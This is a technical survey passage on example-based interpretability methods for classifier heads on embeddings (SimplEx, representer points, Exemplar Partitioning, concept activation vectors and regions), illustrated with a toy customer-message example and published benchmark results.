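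With a nonlinear head, the mixture weights for the embeddings no longer apply to the scores. The two-unit network from the section on hidden units gives C a score of −3 and D a score of 4. An equal mix of those scores is 0.5, but F's score is 1. SimplEx therefore has to find the mixture in the last hidden layer, because the score is a linear function of that layer. The best mixture for F there is 44% C and 56% D, with a residual of 0.4 and a score of 0.92.

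### Two exact explanations of one message

The embedding of F is (3, 1). Half of C (1, 1) plus half of D (5, 1) gives (3, 1), and so does half of B (1, 0) plus half of E (5, 2). Both mixtures have a residual of zero and give the right score. The first describes F as a question about a delivery plus a complaint about a double charge, and the second as "My order is late" plus "Refund my card". A manager who read the second might think the customer had asked for a refund.

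A third exact mixture is 40% A, 20% D and 40% E. Unlike the other two, it includes "My parcel never arrived", which is arguably the message closest in meaning to the second half of F. It also puts 60% of the weight on billing messages instead of 50%.

Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures are not always unique. They prove that every mixture is unique if the corpus embeddings are affinely independent, meaning no corpus embedding is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can satisfy this, so the shop's corpus could have at most three messages. In their main experiments, the explained layer had 50 units, which allows at most 51 instances, but the corpora had 100 and 1,000. Their mixtures may therefore have had equally good alternatives.

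SimplEx starts its search from equal weights and returns the one mixture it reaches, so running it again will not reveal other possible mixtures. A better check is to remove the instances in that mixture from the corpus and rerun SimplEx. Without C and D, B and E still reproduce F exactly, so the first explanation was one of several.

### Tracing the match back to features

To explain why a corpus instance matches, SimplEx compares it with a baseline, such as a black image or an average patient. Let g be the function that turns an input x into the embedding, x₀ the baseline and x_c the corpus instance. The *integrated Jacobian* of feature i is

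j = (x_c,i − x₀,i) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt,

where the integral follows the straight line from x₀ to x_c. It measures how far feature i moves the embedding along the way. SimplEx then projects j onto the shift from the baseline's embedding u₀ to the explained embedding u:

p = (u − u₀)ᵀj / ‖u − u₀‖².

A positive p means the feature moves the embedding in the same direction as the overall shift. If the mixture is exact, the sum of p over all features and corpus instances, weighted by the mixture weights, is one.

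In a test on handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the corpus pixels with the highest p. Blacking out a few of these pixels raised the residual more than blacking out the same number chosen by Integrated Gradients, a standard method that attributes the model's output, rather than its embedding, to input pixels. When they blacked out many pixels, the two methods did equally well.

For a linear head on embeddings, we learn almost nothing from this step. The input is already the embedding, so g leaves it unchanged, and the features are the coordinates. With A as the baseline and F as half C and half D, the first coordinate gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.1. After the 90-degree rotation, the two values swap. The shop's staff learn only that the first coordinate matters, as they did from LIME.

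If the encoder is available, we can include it in g and trace the match to the pixels of the corpus photographs. This is harder for text, because the line from the baseline has to run through the space of token vectors, where most points on it don't correspond to any word. If we only have the stored embeddings, readers have to compare the corpus instances themselves.

### Precision and the clinicians' opinions

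Crabbé and colleagues tested how closely the mixtures reproduce the embeddings and outputs of two networks. One predicted death from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and the other recognised handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. They measured precision with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a method no better than always guessing the average.

SimplEx came close to 1 on both tasks and needed only about five corpus instances per case. Averaging the nearest neighbours did worse, whether their weights were equal or fell with distance, and it deteriorated once more than a few neighbours were included. But SimplEx could have chosen any of these averages, so the best mixture is always at least as close to the embedding. The test therefore shows how much optimising the weights helps, but not whether the resulting explanation is easier to understand.

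The residual helped detect patients from a different population than the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones and explained them all with an American corpus. Sorting by residual picked out the British patients more reliably than the neighbour methods did. When they repeated the test with letters mixed among digits, all the methods did about equally well.

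Another example is a British patient whom the network misclassified. In an American corpus, the matching patients were similar and correctly classified, so the prediction looked sound. In a British corpus, the patient with the most weight was one the network had misclassified, so the same prediction looked doubtful.

Ten clinicians rated statements about a single worked example. The network predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx described Joe as 66% Bill, who had died of it, and 34% Max, who had survived.

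| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients similar or different | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the corpus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of prostate cancer, the prediction for Joe would be in doubt | 6 | 1 | 3 |

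The clinicians agreed most about the value of features, but the feature-level part of SimplEx stops working when the inputs are embeddings. They were divided over the value of choosing the corpus, which Crabbé and colleagues present as a main advantage. The study collected opinions and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone spot a wrong prediction.

### Representer points

SimplEx shows where an embedding lies among known instances, but the head may not have been trained on those instances. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) instead expresses the head's score as a sum over its training instances.

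Take a linear head with weight vector w and training embeddings u₁, …, uₙ. Let sᵢ be its score for uᵢ and Lᵢ its loss there, which measures how wrong the score is. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights. The score of any embedding u is then

s(u) = Σ αᵢ uᵢᵀu, with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ.

The formula holds because the gradient with respect to w is zero at the end of training, so (1/n) Σ (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ) uᵢ + 2λw = 0. Solving for w gives w = Σ αᵢuᵢ, and multiplying by u gives the formula.

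The formula requires a linear last layer, a penalty on that layer's squared weights, and training that ends at a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. Deep networks seldom reach such a point exactly, but a penalised logistic regression on embeddings easily meets all three conditions, because it has only one layer and its training problem has a single minimum that standard solvers can find. If the head has hidden layers, the formula applies to the activations of the last hidden layer.

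For logistic regression, αᵢ is (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn), where yᵢ is 1 for a billing message and 0 for any other, and pᵢ is the head's predicted probability of billing. Billing messages therefore get positive weights and raise the scores of similar messages, while other messages get negative weights and lower the scores of messages similar to them. Messages that the head classifies correctly with near certainty get weights close to zero.

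A training message's contribution also depends on the product uᵢᵀu, which is different from closeness. For F, the product is 17 with E, 16 with D, 4 with C, 3 with B and 0 with A. E is farther from F than C is, but E's product with F is over four times C's because E's embedding is longer. A is at the origin, so it contributes nothing to any score, whatever its α, unless the head has a constant term.

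Yeh and colleagues used the method to investigate an image classifier that misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the training images that counted most against "antelope" included the same four. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labeled as the other animal. Allowing several labels per image, for example, might reduce these errors, but they did not retrain the network to check.

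In another test, they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs and checked the images with the largest weights first. This found wrong labels faster than checking at random.

If the head was trained without the penalty, one can fit a penalised copy of its last layer to the original's outputs. For one image classifier, the copy's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's, and the whole procedure took less than a minute. But the weights then depend on how the copy differs from the original, not on how the original fitted its labels.

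In Crabbé and colleagues' precision test, representer points did extremely badly, with an R² of about −7 for digits and −66 million for cancer patients. The test was unfair, as they partly acknowledge, because they summed over a small corpus when the formula needs every training instance, and their networks had probably not reached a stationary point. The formula also divides by λ, which was only 0.00001 for the cancer network, so small deviations became enormous.

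Even when the formula is exact, it covers only the last layer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* points out that it ignores how the training instances affected the rest of the network. Covering the last layer is enough for a separate head on a fixed encoder. But if the encoder was trained on the same photographs, the formula leaves out their influence on the embeddings.

### Letting the nearest neighbours predict

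We could also predict directly from the nearest instances. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called EBE-DNN, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier that uses embeddings from one layer of a trained network. The explanation is the set of k neighbours, each with a weight of 1/k.

The tests covered every convolutional layer of ResNet18, an image network, on three datasets. On handwritten digits, the neighbours were more accurate than the network with embeddings from almost any layer. On photographs of animals and vehicles, they came close to the network's accuracy with layers 16 and 19 but did much worse with layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer, and ten worked well.

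This explanation is exact for the neighbours' own predictions, but it may not explain the network's. Dong and colleagues compared accuracies, not individual predictions, so we don't know how often the neighbours agree with the network. Livanos and Davidson's backbones have the same limitation.

The choice of distance matters too. By ordinary distance, C and D tie as F's nearest neighbours, and they have different labels. By cosine similarity, which Dong and colleagues used, E is nearest and D is second, so F goes to billing.

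### Embeddings made of similarities

All these methods start from coordinates that mean nothing and add an explanation afterwards. An alternative is to replace the coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose some instances a₁, …, aₘ as anchors and describe each instance x by its cosine similarities to them:

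r(x) = (cos(u, u_a₁), …, cos(u, u_aₘ)).

With C and D as anchors, F becomes (0.89, 0.99). The first number is now "similarity to 'Where is my delivery?'" and the second is "similarity to 'I was charged twice'". Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the original embeddings doesn't change either number. Shifting them all by the same amount does, because the angles are measured from the origin.

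The aim was to make separately trained networks compatible. A classifier of English product reviews could also classify Spanish reviews embedded by a Spanish encoder, using the same anchor reviews in both languages. It reached an F1 score of 82.8, compared with 43.7 using ordinary embeddings. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes, cosine similarity only compares vectors from the same space, so each encoder has to embed the anchors itself.

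This helps with explanation because a coordinate's label can stay valid after retraining, which an ordinary coordinate's label would not. The coordinate's values may still change. In Moschella and colleagues' tests on a large collection of photographs, classifiers scored 73 to 82 with the encoder they were trained on and 31 to 62 with a different one.

Cosine similarity also discards the length of an embedding. A message at (1.5, 0.5) has the same similarity to every anchor as F does, but the shop's head sends only F to billing. Any head that takes only these similarities as input would give both messages the same output. Encoders that output only vectors of length one avoid this problem.

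Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) use the same idea in *LDIR* to make readable text embeddings. They choose 200 or 500 anchor texts from about 6.8 million sentences by farthest point sampling, which is how Gonzalez's method picks cluster centres. In their tests, this generally worked better than random sampling or k-means.

The table compares LDIR with AnglE, the encoder it uses here, and with two other readable embeddings. CQG-MBQA records the answers to thousands of yes/no questions about a text, and a bag of words counts its words. The columns show average scores out of 100 for judging how similar two sentences are, finding relevant documents and grouping texts by topic.

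| Embedding | Dimensions | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| LDIR | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Bag of words | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

LDIR clearly outperforms the other readable embeddings while using far fewer dimensions. It scores slightly below AnglE on similarity but almost ten points lower on retrieval, so a search engine using it would return noticeably worse results.

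Building the anchors into the embedding makes other explanations readable too. Each weight in a linear head that takes LDIR embeddings corresponds to a readable text, as does each weight that LIME would give to a coordinate. The explanation describes the head's real inputs, so it needs no surrogate. However, a head trained on the original embeddings must first be retrained on LDIR embeddings, and the new head may make different predictions.

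### Similar in what respect?

We can name a coordinate after its anchor text, but a similarity score doesn't show what the two texts have in common. F and D have a similarity of 0.99. Both are complaints that mention a charge, written in the first person and the past tense. The score is a single number, so we can't tell from it which of these features the encoder picked up. If it was mostly the tone, the head may also route to billing angry messages about late parcels.

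An example from Wang and colleagues raises the same question. A paper on recognising names in languages with complex word forms scores 0.76 with an anchor on named entity recognition, which is easy to understand. It also scores 0.53 with an anchor on predicting emotions from conversations with tutoring software. The paper and this second anchor might match because both are about language, prediction or computer science in general. The paper even scores 0.38 with an anchor about antennas, so a moderate score may mean very little.

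Wang and colleagues accept that overall similarity is less explicit than an answer to a question. They tried to separate its aspects by measuring similarity to 200 anchors under each of four encoders, trained for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference. This version averaged 61.4 on three similarity benchmarks, compared with 81.4 for the standard version with 500 anchors. The encoders also differed, so the separation may not have caused the whole drop.

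The LDIR paper also measures readability by *cognitive load*, the number of dimensions that are "on" for both texts in a pair. A 500-dimension version of LDIR has a load of 14, compared with 449 for CQG-MBQA. But this version turns on only the 25 highest similarities for each text, so its load can't exceed 25. Cognitive load measures how many anchors a reader must consider, but not whether the reader can tell why they match. No one has tested LDIR's readability with people.

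### Adding up the mixtures

SimplEx explains one case at a time, but we can average its weights over many cases. If w_c,k is the weight of corpus instance c in the mixture for case k, its average weight over N cases is

W_c = (1/N) Σ w_c,k.

If the head is linear and the mixtures are exact, the head's average score is Σ W_c s(u_c), so the average weights W_c show how much each corpus message contributes to it. These weights are not unique either, because describing F by B and E instead of C and D moves weight from C and D to B and E.

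Averages also hide how instances combine in individual cases. Suppose one shop receives only messages like C and messages like D, in equal numbers, and another receives only messages like F. With C and D as the corpus, both shops have average weights of 0.5 on C and 0.5 on D, and an average score of 3. The head sends half of the first shop's messages to billing, but it sends all of the second shop's there. The averages don't show that the first shop's customers write about one problem at a time and the second shop's write about two.

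Averaging separately for each predicted class helps somewhat. The average for billing messages would be all D in the first shop, and half C and half D in the second. But an average within a class can still merge different kinds of message. It also helps to report how often each corpus message has most of the weight in a case.

Representer points don't need averaging, because w = Σ αᵢuᵢ describes a linear head for every possible input. They are a global explanation in the strict sense, with perfect fidelity, but the sum has a term for every training instance. Someone who wants to show a manager only the ten messages with the largest weights would have to check how often those ten terms alone give the same prediction as the head.

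## Can regions of a hidden layer be anchored to instances?

Exemplars and mixtures start from known instances, but we can also divide the space into regions and explain each region by the instances that fall in it. To explain a new message, we find its region and read the messages already there. This works in the embedding space and in any hidden layer of the head, but is only useful if the instances in a region have something in common that affects the head's output.

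### Early partitions

An early method, described by Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018), in *YASENN*, groups instances by their activations in every layer of a network:

1. It trains one small decision tree for each layer, including the input but not the output. The first tree predicts the network's output from the input. Each later tree uses its own layer's activations to predict the error that the earlier trees left.
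2. It records which leaf of each tree an instance reaches. This list of leaves is the instance's code, and all instances with the same code form one part.
3. It trains a simple model, the inspector, to distinguish the instances in one part from the others.

We can try this on the shop's two-unit network, with one split per tree. The first tree splits on the first coordinate, which separates A, B and C from D, E and F. It predicts each group's average score, −3.33 for the first group and 3 for the second. The prediction of 3 is too high for F, which scores 1, and too low for D and E, which score 4. The second tree takes the two hidden units as input and separates D and E from the rest. The codes therefore divide the messages into {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}.

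The inspector can use different features from the network. The shop's network receives two coordinates, but the inspector could receive the words of the messages and find that F's part combines "charged" with "delivery". Explaining a head on embeddings requires this kind of inspector. Zharov and colleagues describe using different features as an extension, but in their experiments the inspectors used the same pixels or words as the networks.

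One of those networks classified film reviews by the words they contain. Its reviews fell into 16 parts, and in two large parts the network predicted "positive" with near certainty. Reviews in one part contained words of praise, while those in the other mostly lacked words of criticism. The network's output alone would not have separated these two groups. Zharov and colleagues suggest trusting the network less on the second group, although they don't report whether it made more mistakes there.

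The number of possible codes grows quickly with depth. Ten trees with four leaves each allow about a million. The parts come from decision trees, so rotating the embeddings can also change them. One sensible precaution in YASENN is to give no explanation for instances whose output the trees predict badly, or for codes that few instances share.

*Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses a map instead of codes. It projects a layer's activations for many photographs into two dimensions, divides the map into a grid, and averages the activations in each square. For each square, it then generates an image that would produce roughly that average. This gives an overview of the whole layer, but the generated images are not raw instances. For a head on embeddings, we would have to fill the squares with real photographs.

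### Regions of similar on/off states

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, draw a region around one chosen instance, the target. They record only whether each unit is on, meaning its output is positive, or off. The distance between two instances is the number of units that are in different states. They build a *relaxed decision region* as follows:

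1. Find the k instances closest to the target by this distance, counting the target itself. They recommend a k of 5 to 10.
2. Keep the units that have the same state in all k instances.
3. From these, choose the t units whose state is rarest among all the other instances. They recommend a t of 9 to 15.
4. Put every instance that matches on all t units in the region.

Suppose the target is D ("I was charged twice"), with k = 2 and t = 1. The two closest instances are D and E, for which unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. Unit 1 is also on for F, but unit 2 is on for all four other messages. The method therefore chooses unit 2, and the region is {D, E}, the messages that show no sign of a delivery problem.

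If every unit had to match, the regions would be the clusters of Picchiotti and Gori. Requiring only t units to match makes the regions larger. The best set of t units is also easy to compute, because each unit adds to the objective separately and the units can therefore be picked one at a time.

To test the regions, Chang and colleagues trained three image networks to distinguish cats from dogs and checked whether the regions also reflected breeds, which were not labeled in the training data. The table shows the average share of each group that had the same breed as its target, over 50 targets. All the methods produced groups of equal size.

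| How the group was formed | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest by ordinary distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |
| Nearest by cosine similarity | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| Nearest by on/off states | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Relaxed decision region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |

Comparing on/off states accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary distance, and selecting units adds less. On MobileNetV2, a region built from cosine neighbours did as well as one built from on/off neighbours.

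Even in the best case, about 60% of a region's animals were of a different breed from the target. The regions could still be meaningful, since the score measures only breed, the property for which labels were available. A region of white animals lying down, for example, would be easy to describe but would score badly.

The regions can also suggest why a network made a mistake. One network labeled a photograph of a French bulldog as a Saluki, a tall, slender dog. Chang and colleagues chose the units that best separated this photograph and its neighbors from correctly labeled French bulldogs. After looking at the images in the region, they concluded that the network had responded to long legs. This is plausible, but another viewer might have named a different feature.

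The method needs only the hidden units and a collection of instances, so it could run on a head that takes embeddings. But it produces one region per target, and these regions can overlap or leave parts of the layer unexplained.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides a whole layer at once and anchors each region to a real instance. The experiments use language models, which compute a separate activation vector for every token, so the raw instance behind a vector is a token in its surrounding text. The method goes through the vectors once:

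1. It compares each new vector with all the exemplars found so far.
2. If the nearest exemplar is within a threshold θ, the vector joins that exemplar's region.
3. Otherwise, the vector becomes the exemplar of a new region.
4. The pass ends when a whole batch, usually 16,384 vectors, produces no new exemplar.

For each region, the program stores the exemplar, the average of the members, the number of members and how closely they agree. It can also keep a list of the texts the members came from. It involves no training and doesn't need to keep all the vectors in memory.

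Suppose θ = 2 and we use ordinary distance on the shop's embeddings, starting with A ("My parcel never arrived"). A becomes the first exemplar, and B and C join its region. D is 5.1 away from A, so it starts a second region, which E and F join. The regions are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, the same groups that the head's predictions form.

Like the covers described earlier, this pass gives every instance seen so far an exemplar within a fixed radius, but it doesn't minimize the number of exemplars. Still, if m instances cover the data with a radius of θ/2, the pass produces at most m exemplars. Any two exemplars are more than θ apart, since otherwise the later one would have joined a region instead of starting one. Two exemplars within θ/2 of the same instance would be at most θ apart, so each of the m instances can cover at most one exemplar. The six messages need three exemplars at radius 1,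 so the pass produces at most three at θ = 2, whatever the reading order.

### Setting the threshold

The user sets θ indirectly, by choosing a percentile p. The program measures the distances between pairs of vectors in a sample and sets θ so that p percent of the pairs are at most θ apart. Of the 15 pairs of messages in the shop, 6 are at most 2 apart, so θ = 2 corresponds to p = 40. Realistic values of p are much lower. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295.

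A percentile transfers between layers more easily than a distance, but as with the coverage radius, someone still has to read some pairs to judge whether it is suitable.

For a given threshold, the number of regions depends on the data. In layer 20, conversations produced 89 regions and computer code produced 42. This suggests that the model represents conversations in more varied ways, but the stopping rule may explain part of the difference. Shorter texts give fewer vectors per batch, so a batch is more likely to contain nothing new.

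The method compares the directions of vectors from their average by subtracting the average vector and scaling each result to length one before measuring distances. In the shop, the average embedding is (2.5, 0.83). From there, F's direction lies between those of D and E, and F differs from them mainly in being closer to the average. Scaling removes this difference, so F would look like an ordinary billing message and its connection to deliveries would disappear. Rumbelow acknowledges that the method can't represent features that depend on a vector's length, and hasn't yet compared other distance measures.

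### Reading a new activation

A new vector belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar. A person can then read the texts of the exemplar and the region's other members. For a language model, they can also pass the region's average vector through the model's last step, which scores possible next tokens, and read the highest-scoring tokens. Most encoders have no such step, so their embeddings would have to be explained by the texts or photographs alone.

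Every vector has a nearest exemplar, even a vector unlike anything in the data. A large distance to that exemplar can be a warning that the vector is unlike the data. An earlier version of the paper reports that strings of random tokens lay farther from their nearest exemplars than ordinary text did, although the gap was smaller in deeper layers.

Recording the distances to all the exemplars preserves more information than keeping only the nearest one. The distances could show that a message like F lies between two regions, which the name of its region could not show.

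### How well do the regions detect concepts?

The main test uses AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method detects 500 concepts in texts. In this test, the method works from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B-it. The score is the mean AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

The table compares regions to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The standard SAE entry uses the direction whose published description supplied the concept. SAE-A instead uses the direction that best separates labeled examples of the concept. The supervised probe is a classifier trained on labeled examples.

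| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, using region averages | 0.937 |
| SAE-A | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, using exemplars | 0.832 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.755 |

An earlier version of the paper reported 0.881 for Exemplar Partitioning, slightly below SAE-A, so its lead is recent. The lead also depends on using the averages. The exemplars, which a person can look up, unlike the averages, do clearly worse, probably because a single vector also carries details of its text that are unrelated to the concept. A sensible compromise is to detect the concept with the average and show the reader several members of the region.

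A dictionary of 5,796 regions for this layer took 3.6 million tokens to build, while the autoencoders used for comparison took 4 billion, about 1,100 times as many. Rumbelow cautions that this isn't a direct comparison of computation, because the method also has to compare each vector with the exemplars. With 2,304 numbers per vector, those comparisons take at most about 5 × 10¹³ multiplications, less than 1% of what it takes to run a model with two billion weights on the same tokens. The method therefore still uses less computation, though the exact factor is uncertain.

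In a public comment on the method, Riya Tyagi pointed out that the AxBench results use the best region for each concept. The results show that a good region exists, but not that a region picked at random would mean anything to a reader. Tyagi also questioned the use of AUROC, which ranks texts by a graded score, because a vector is either in a region or not.

Another benchmark, SAEBench, tests membership directly. It trains classifiers to predict properties such as topic or sentiment from the share of a text's tokens that fall in each region. With 203 regions in layer 12, the classifiers were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for classifiers that used the original activations. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5% of the original accuracy, but used almost nine times as many numbers per text as an activation has. When limited to one number, classifiers scored 64.1% with the best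 region and 65.2% with the best coordinate, so a single region was no more informative than a single coordinate.

### Do regions match the directions of a sparse autoencoder?

If two very different methods found the same features, we would have more reason to believe the features belong to the model. Rumbelow compared the regions of layer 12 with about 16,000 autoencoder directions by listing up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region and each direction, then measuring how much the lists overlapped. A match counted as strong if the F1 score for the overlap exceeded 0.5, which for two full lists means more than 50 shared tokens.

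About one region in five had a strong match when there were 203 regions, and about one in nine when there were 20,295. Fewer than 1% of the autoencoder's directions had a strong match among the 203 regions. A small dictionary can't match thousands of directions, but even the largest dictionary matched only 6.7% of them.

The two methods therefore mostly find different things. The low overlap doesn't show which method is closer to what the model uses, and Rumbelow notes that it doesn't prove that either method misses concepts the other finds. Still, a reader who studies only one method shouldn't treat its list as the model's complete set of concepts.

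### One concept in several regions

Tyagi's main objection is that clustering may split a concept. One region could combine happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another could combine happiness with delicious food. Both would separate happy texts from sad ones, but neither would contain all the happy texts. The same happens in the shop when A and D are the exemplars, because "delivery problem" applies to A, B, C and F, but F is in D's region.

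The author replied that nobody knows the correct answer for a model of realistic size. The model may have two representations of happiness, and a method that forces them into one would look better to us but misrepresent the model. Tests that intervene in the model are better evidence than regions that look sensible. In small experiments, using some regions to change activations changed the models' behaviour.

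Tyagi agreed that two representations should stay separate, but argued that encouraging each input to activate only a few features doesn't impose human concepts. One suggestion was to require new exemplars to lie much farther apart than the joining threshold, and to skip vectors in between while building the dictionary. No results for this variant have appeared.

An artificial test in the paper shows that splitting happens. Rumbelow ran Gemma-2-2B on 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. The prompts use three colours, which make six ordered pairs. The table shows how well the regions matched the final colour and the colour pair at three settings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

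| Number of regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With three regions, one is for prompts that end in "red". With seven, those prompts split by the colour in brackets. With 29, the regions match neither grouping well. We can choose the right setting here because we designed the prompts, but for real texts we wouldn't know which grouping to look for.

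Dividing a layer into only a few regions loses information, but a prompt's distances to the other exemplars recover part of it. With three regions, the region nearest to a prompt matched the prompt's final colour, the second nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the missing colour.

When explaining a head, splitting one concept across regions does less harm than mixing several concepts in one region. If "delivery problem" occupies two regions and the head treats both the same way, a reader has more regions to look at but isn't misled. But the exemplar of a region that contains both billing and delivery messages misrepresents some of them. We can check for mixing by comparing the head's predictions within each region. Splitting is harder to detect because someone has to notice that two regions mean the same thing.

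### The order of the data

In the shop example, reading F first changes the result, even with the same messages and threshold. F becomes an exemplar, and A starts a second region, which B and C join. D joins F, but E is 2.24 away from F, so it starts a third region. Once all three exemplars are known, D moves to E's region because it is closer to E than to F. The final regions are {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}, so F no longer shares a region with the billing messages.

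To see how much this matters in practice, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from the same texts in different orders and paired up their regions. Stability was the average cosine similarity between the averages of paired regions. It depended on how many members a region had and how closely they agreed, which the score

D = log₁₀(|C| × c²)

combines. Here |C| is the number of members and c is their agreement. Dictionaries with about 1,200 regions had an average stability of 0.59 in the lowest fifth of regions by this score and 0.82 in the highest fifth. The rank correlation between the score and stability was about 0.68 at every setting tested.

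Since the score needs only one dictionary, a user can rank the regions and start with the most dependable ones. But where vectors are spread evenly, there are no natural boundaries, so any division will still be partly arbitrary. The least stable regions may also be the interesting ones, because a group of unusual messages has few members.

### A secret word that the texts don't contain

A person reading the instances can miss what a region represents. Rumbelow examined 21 language models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow gave each trained model and the original model the same prompts, then looked for regions that only the trained model reached. For 17 of the models, one of these regions had the secret word among its four highest-scoring tokens. For two more, a region gave related words, such as "novels" for "book".

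This result makes the method seem better at uncovering secrets than it is, because selecting the region relied on knowing the answer. Examining only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model revealed the secret in 13 of the 21 cases.

The activations came from positions just before the model's answer. Only one of 500 transcripts for "gold" contained the word, so someone reading the texts behind the region would almost never have seen it. The region could be interpreted only because a language model can turn its activations into tokens. With a head on embeddings, the same reader would have a group of prompts that clearly belong together in the model but no way to see why.

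## How do instances and words give meaning to directions in embedding space?

A partition assigns each message to one region, even if the message is about both a charge and a delivery. Directions avoid this problem because a message can score highly on several of them. The score of an embedding u on a direction d, a vector of length one, is dᵀu. Rotating the space changes both d and u but not the score. A direction is itself only a list of numbers, so to interpret it, someone has to work out what the high-scoring messages have in common.

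People can start from a concept and look for its direction, or let a program find directions in a large set of embeddings and name them afterwards. They can also compare the embeddings with the embeddings of words.

### Concept activation vectors

If you already have a concept in mind, you can find its direction with labeled instances. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe the standard method:

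1. A person collects instances that show the concept, such as striped animals, and others that don't.
2. The encoder, or the part of the network up to the chosen layer, turns them all into vectors.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. Its weight vector v points towards the instances with the concept and is called the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each instance, a program computes the sensitivity of class k to the concept, S = vᵀ∇s_k(u), where s_k is the model's output for class k.

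The sensitivity measures how fast the output rises as the embedding moves in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's instances with positive sensitivity.

In the shop, messages A, B, C and F concern a delivery, and D and E don't. The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap puts its boundary at x = 4, halfway between F and D, so v = (−1, 0). The head's score is the first coordinate, whose gradient is (1, 0). The sensitivity is therefore −1 for every message, and the TCAV score of billing for "delivery" is 0. Moving a message towards the delivery messages correctly makes billing less likely.

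However, a linear head has the same gradient everywhere, so with two classes the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, unless the sensitivity is exactly zero. The TCAV score also doesn't show how strongly the concept matters. The sensitivities are more informative, especially for a nonlinear head. For the two-unit network, the sensitivity is −2 for F and −1 for D and E, because the network's score is steeper around F.

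The classifier's success on its training instances proves very little, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can separate d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. With 768 dimensions, it could separate 100 messages from 100 others even if they had been split at random. The concept's direction is meaningful only if it also separates instances the classifier hasn't seen.

### From a vector to a region

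Concept activation vectors depend on a flat boundary that separates instances with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that training doesn't ensure such a boundary exists. A network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras needs a layer in which the four classes are linearly separable. But that layer may place the two striped classes, tigers and zebras, at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two. No straight line then separates the striped animals from the others.

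The same happens in the shop with the word "my", which appears in A, B, C and E. F lies exactly halfway between B and E, so any line that has B and E on the same side also has F on that side, even though F doesn't contain the word.

*Concept activation regions* drop the assumption of linear separability. They assume only that instances with the concept form some clusters and instances without it form others, so that nearby points in a crowded part of the space agree about the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the concept's density at u as

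ρ(u) = (average of k(u, p) over instances p with the concept) − (average of k(u, n) over instances n without it),

where k is a kernel, as in MMD-critic. The region could be everywhere that ρ is positive. To save computation with large sets, they fit a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the instances to draw its boundary.

With k = exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between two embeddings, the density of "my" is positive at A, B, C and E and negative at D and F. The region has one part on the delivery side and another around E. With the wider kernel from the section on exemplars, exp(−d²/2), the density at E is negative because D is close. The user therefore has to choose the kernel's width, much as they would choose a coverage radius.

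The TCAR score, the regional counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's instances that fall inside the region. For "my", it is one third for billing messages and 1 for the others. This difference doesn't show that "my" counts against billing, because the TCAR score contains no gradient and measures only overlap. If we group the messages by their correct labels instead of the head's predictions, the calculation doesn't use the head. The score makes more sense for a layer trained together with the rest of the network, because the layer's arrangement then reflects what the network learned, whereas a fixed encoder's embeddings are the same for every head.

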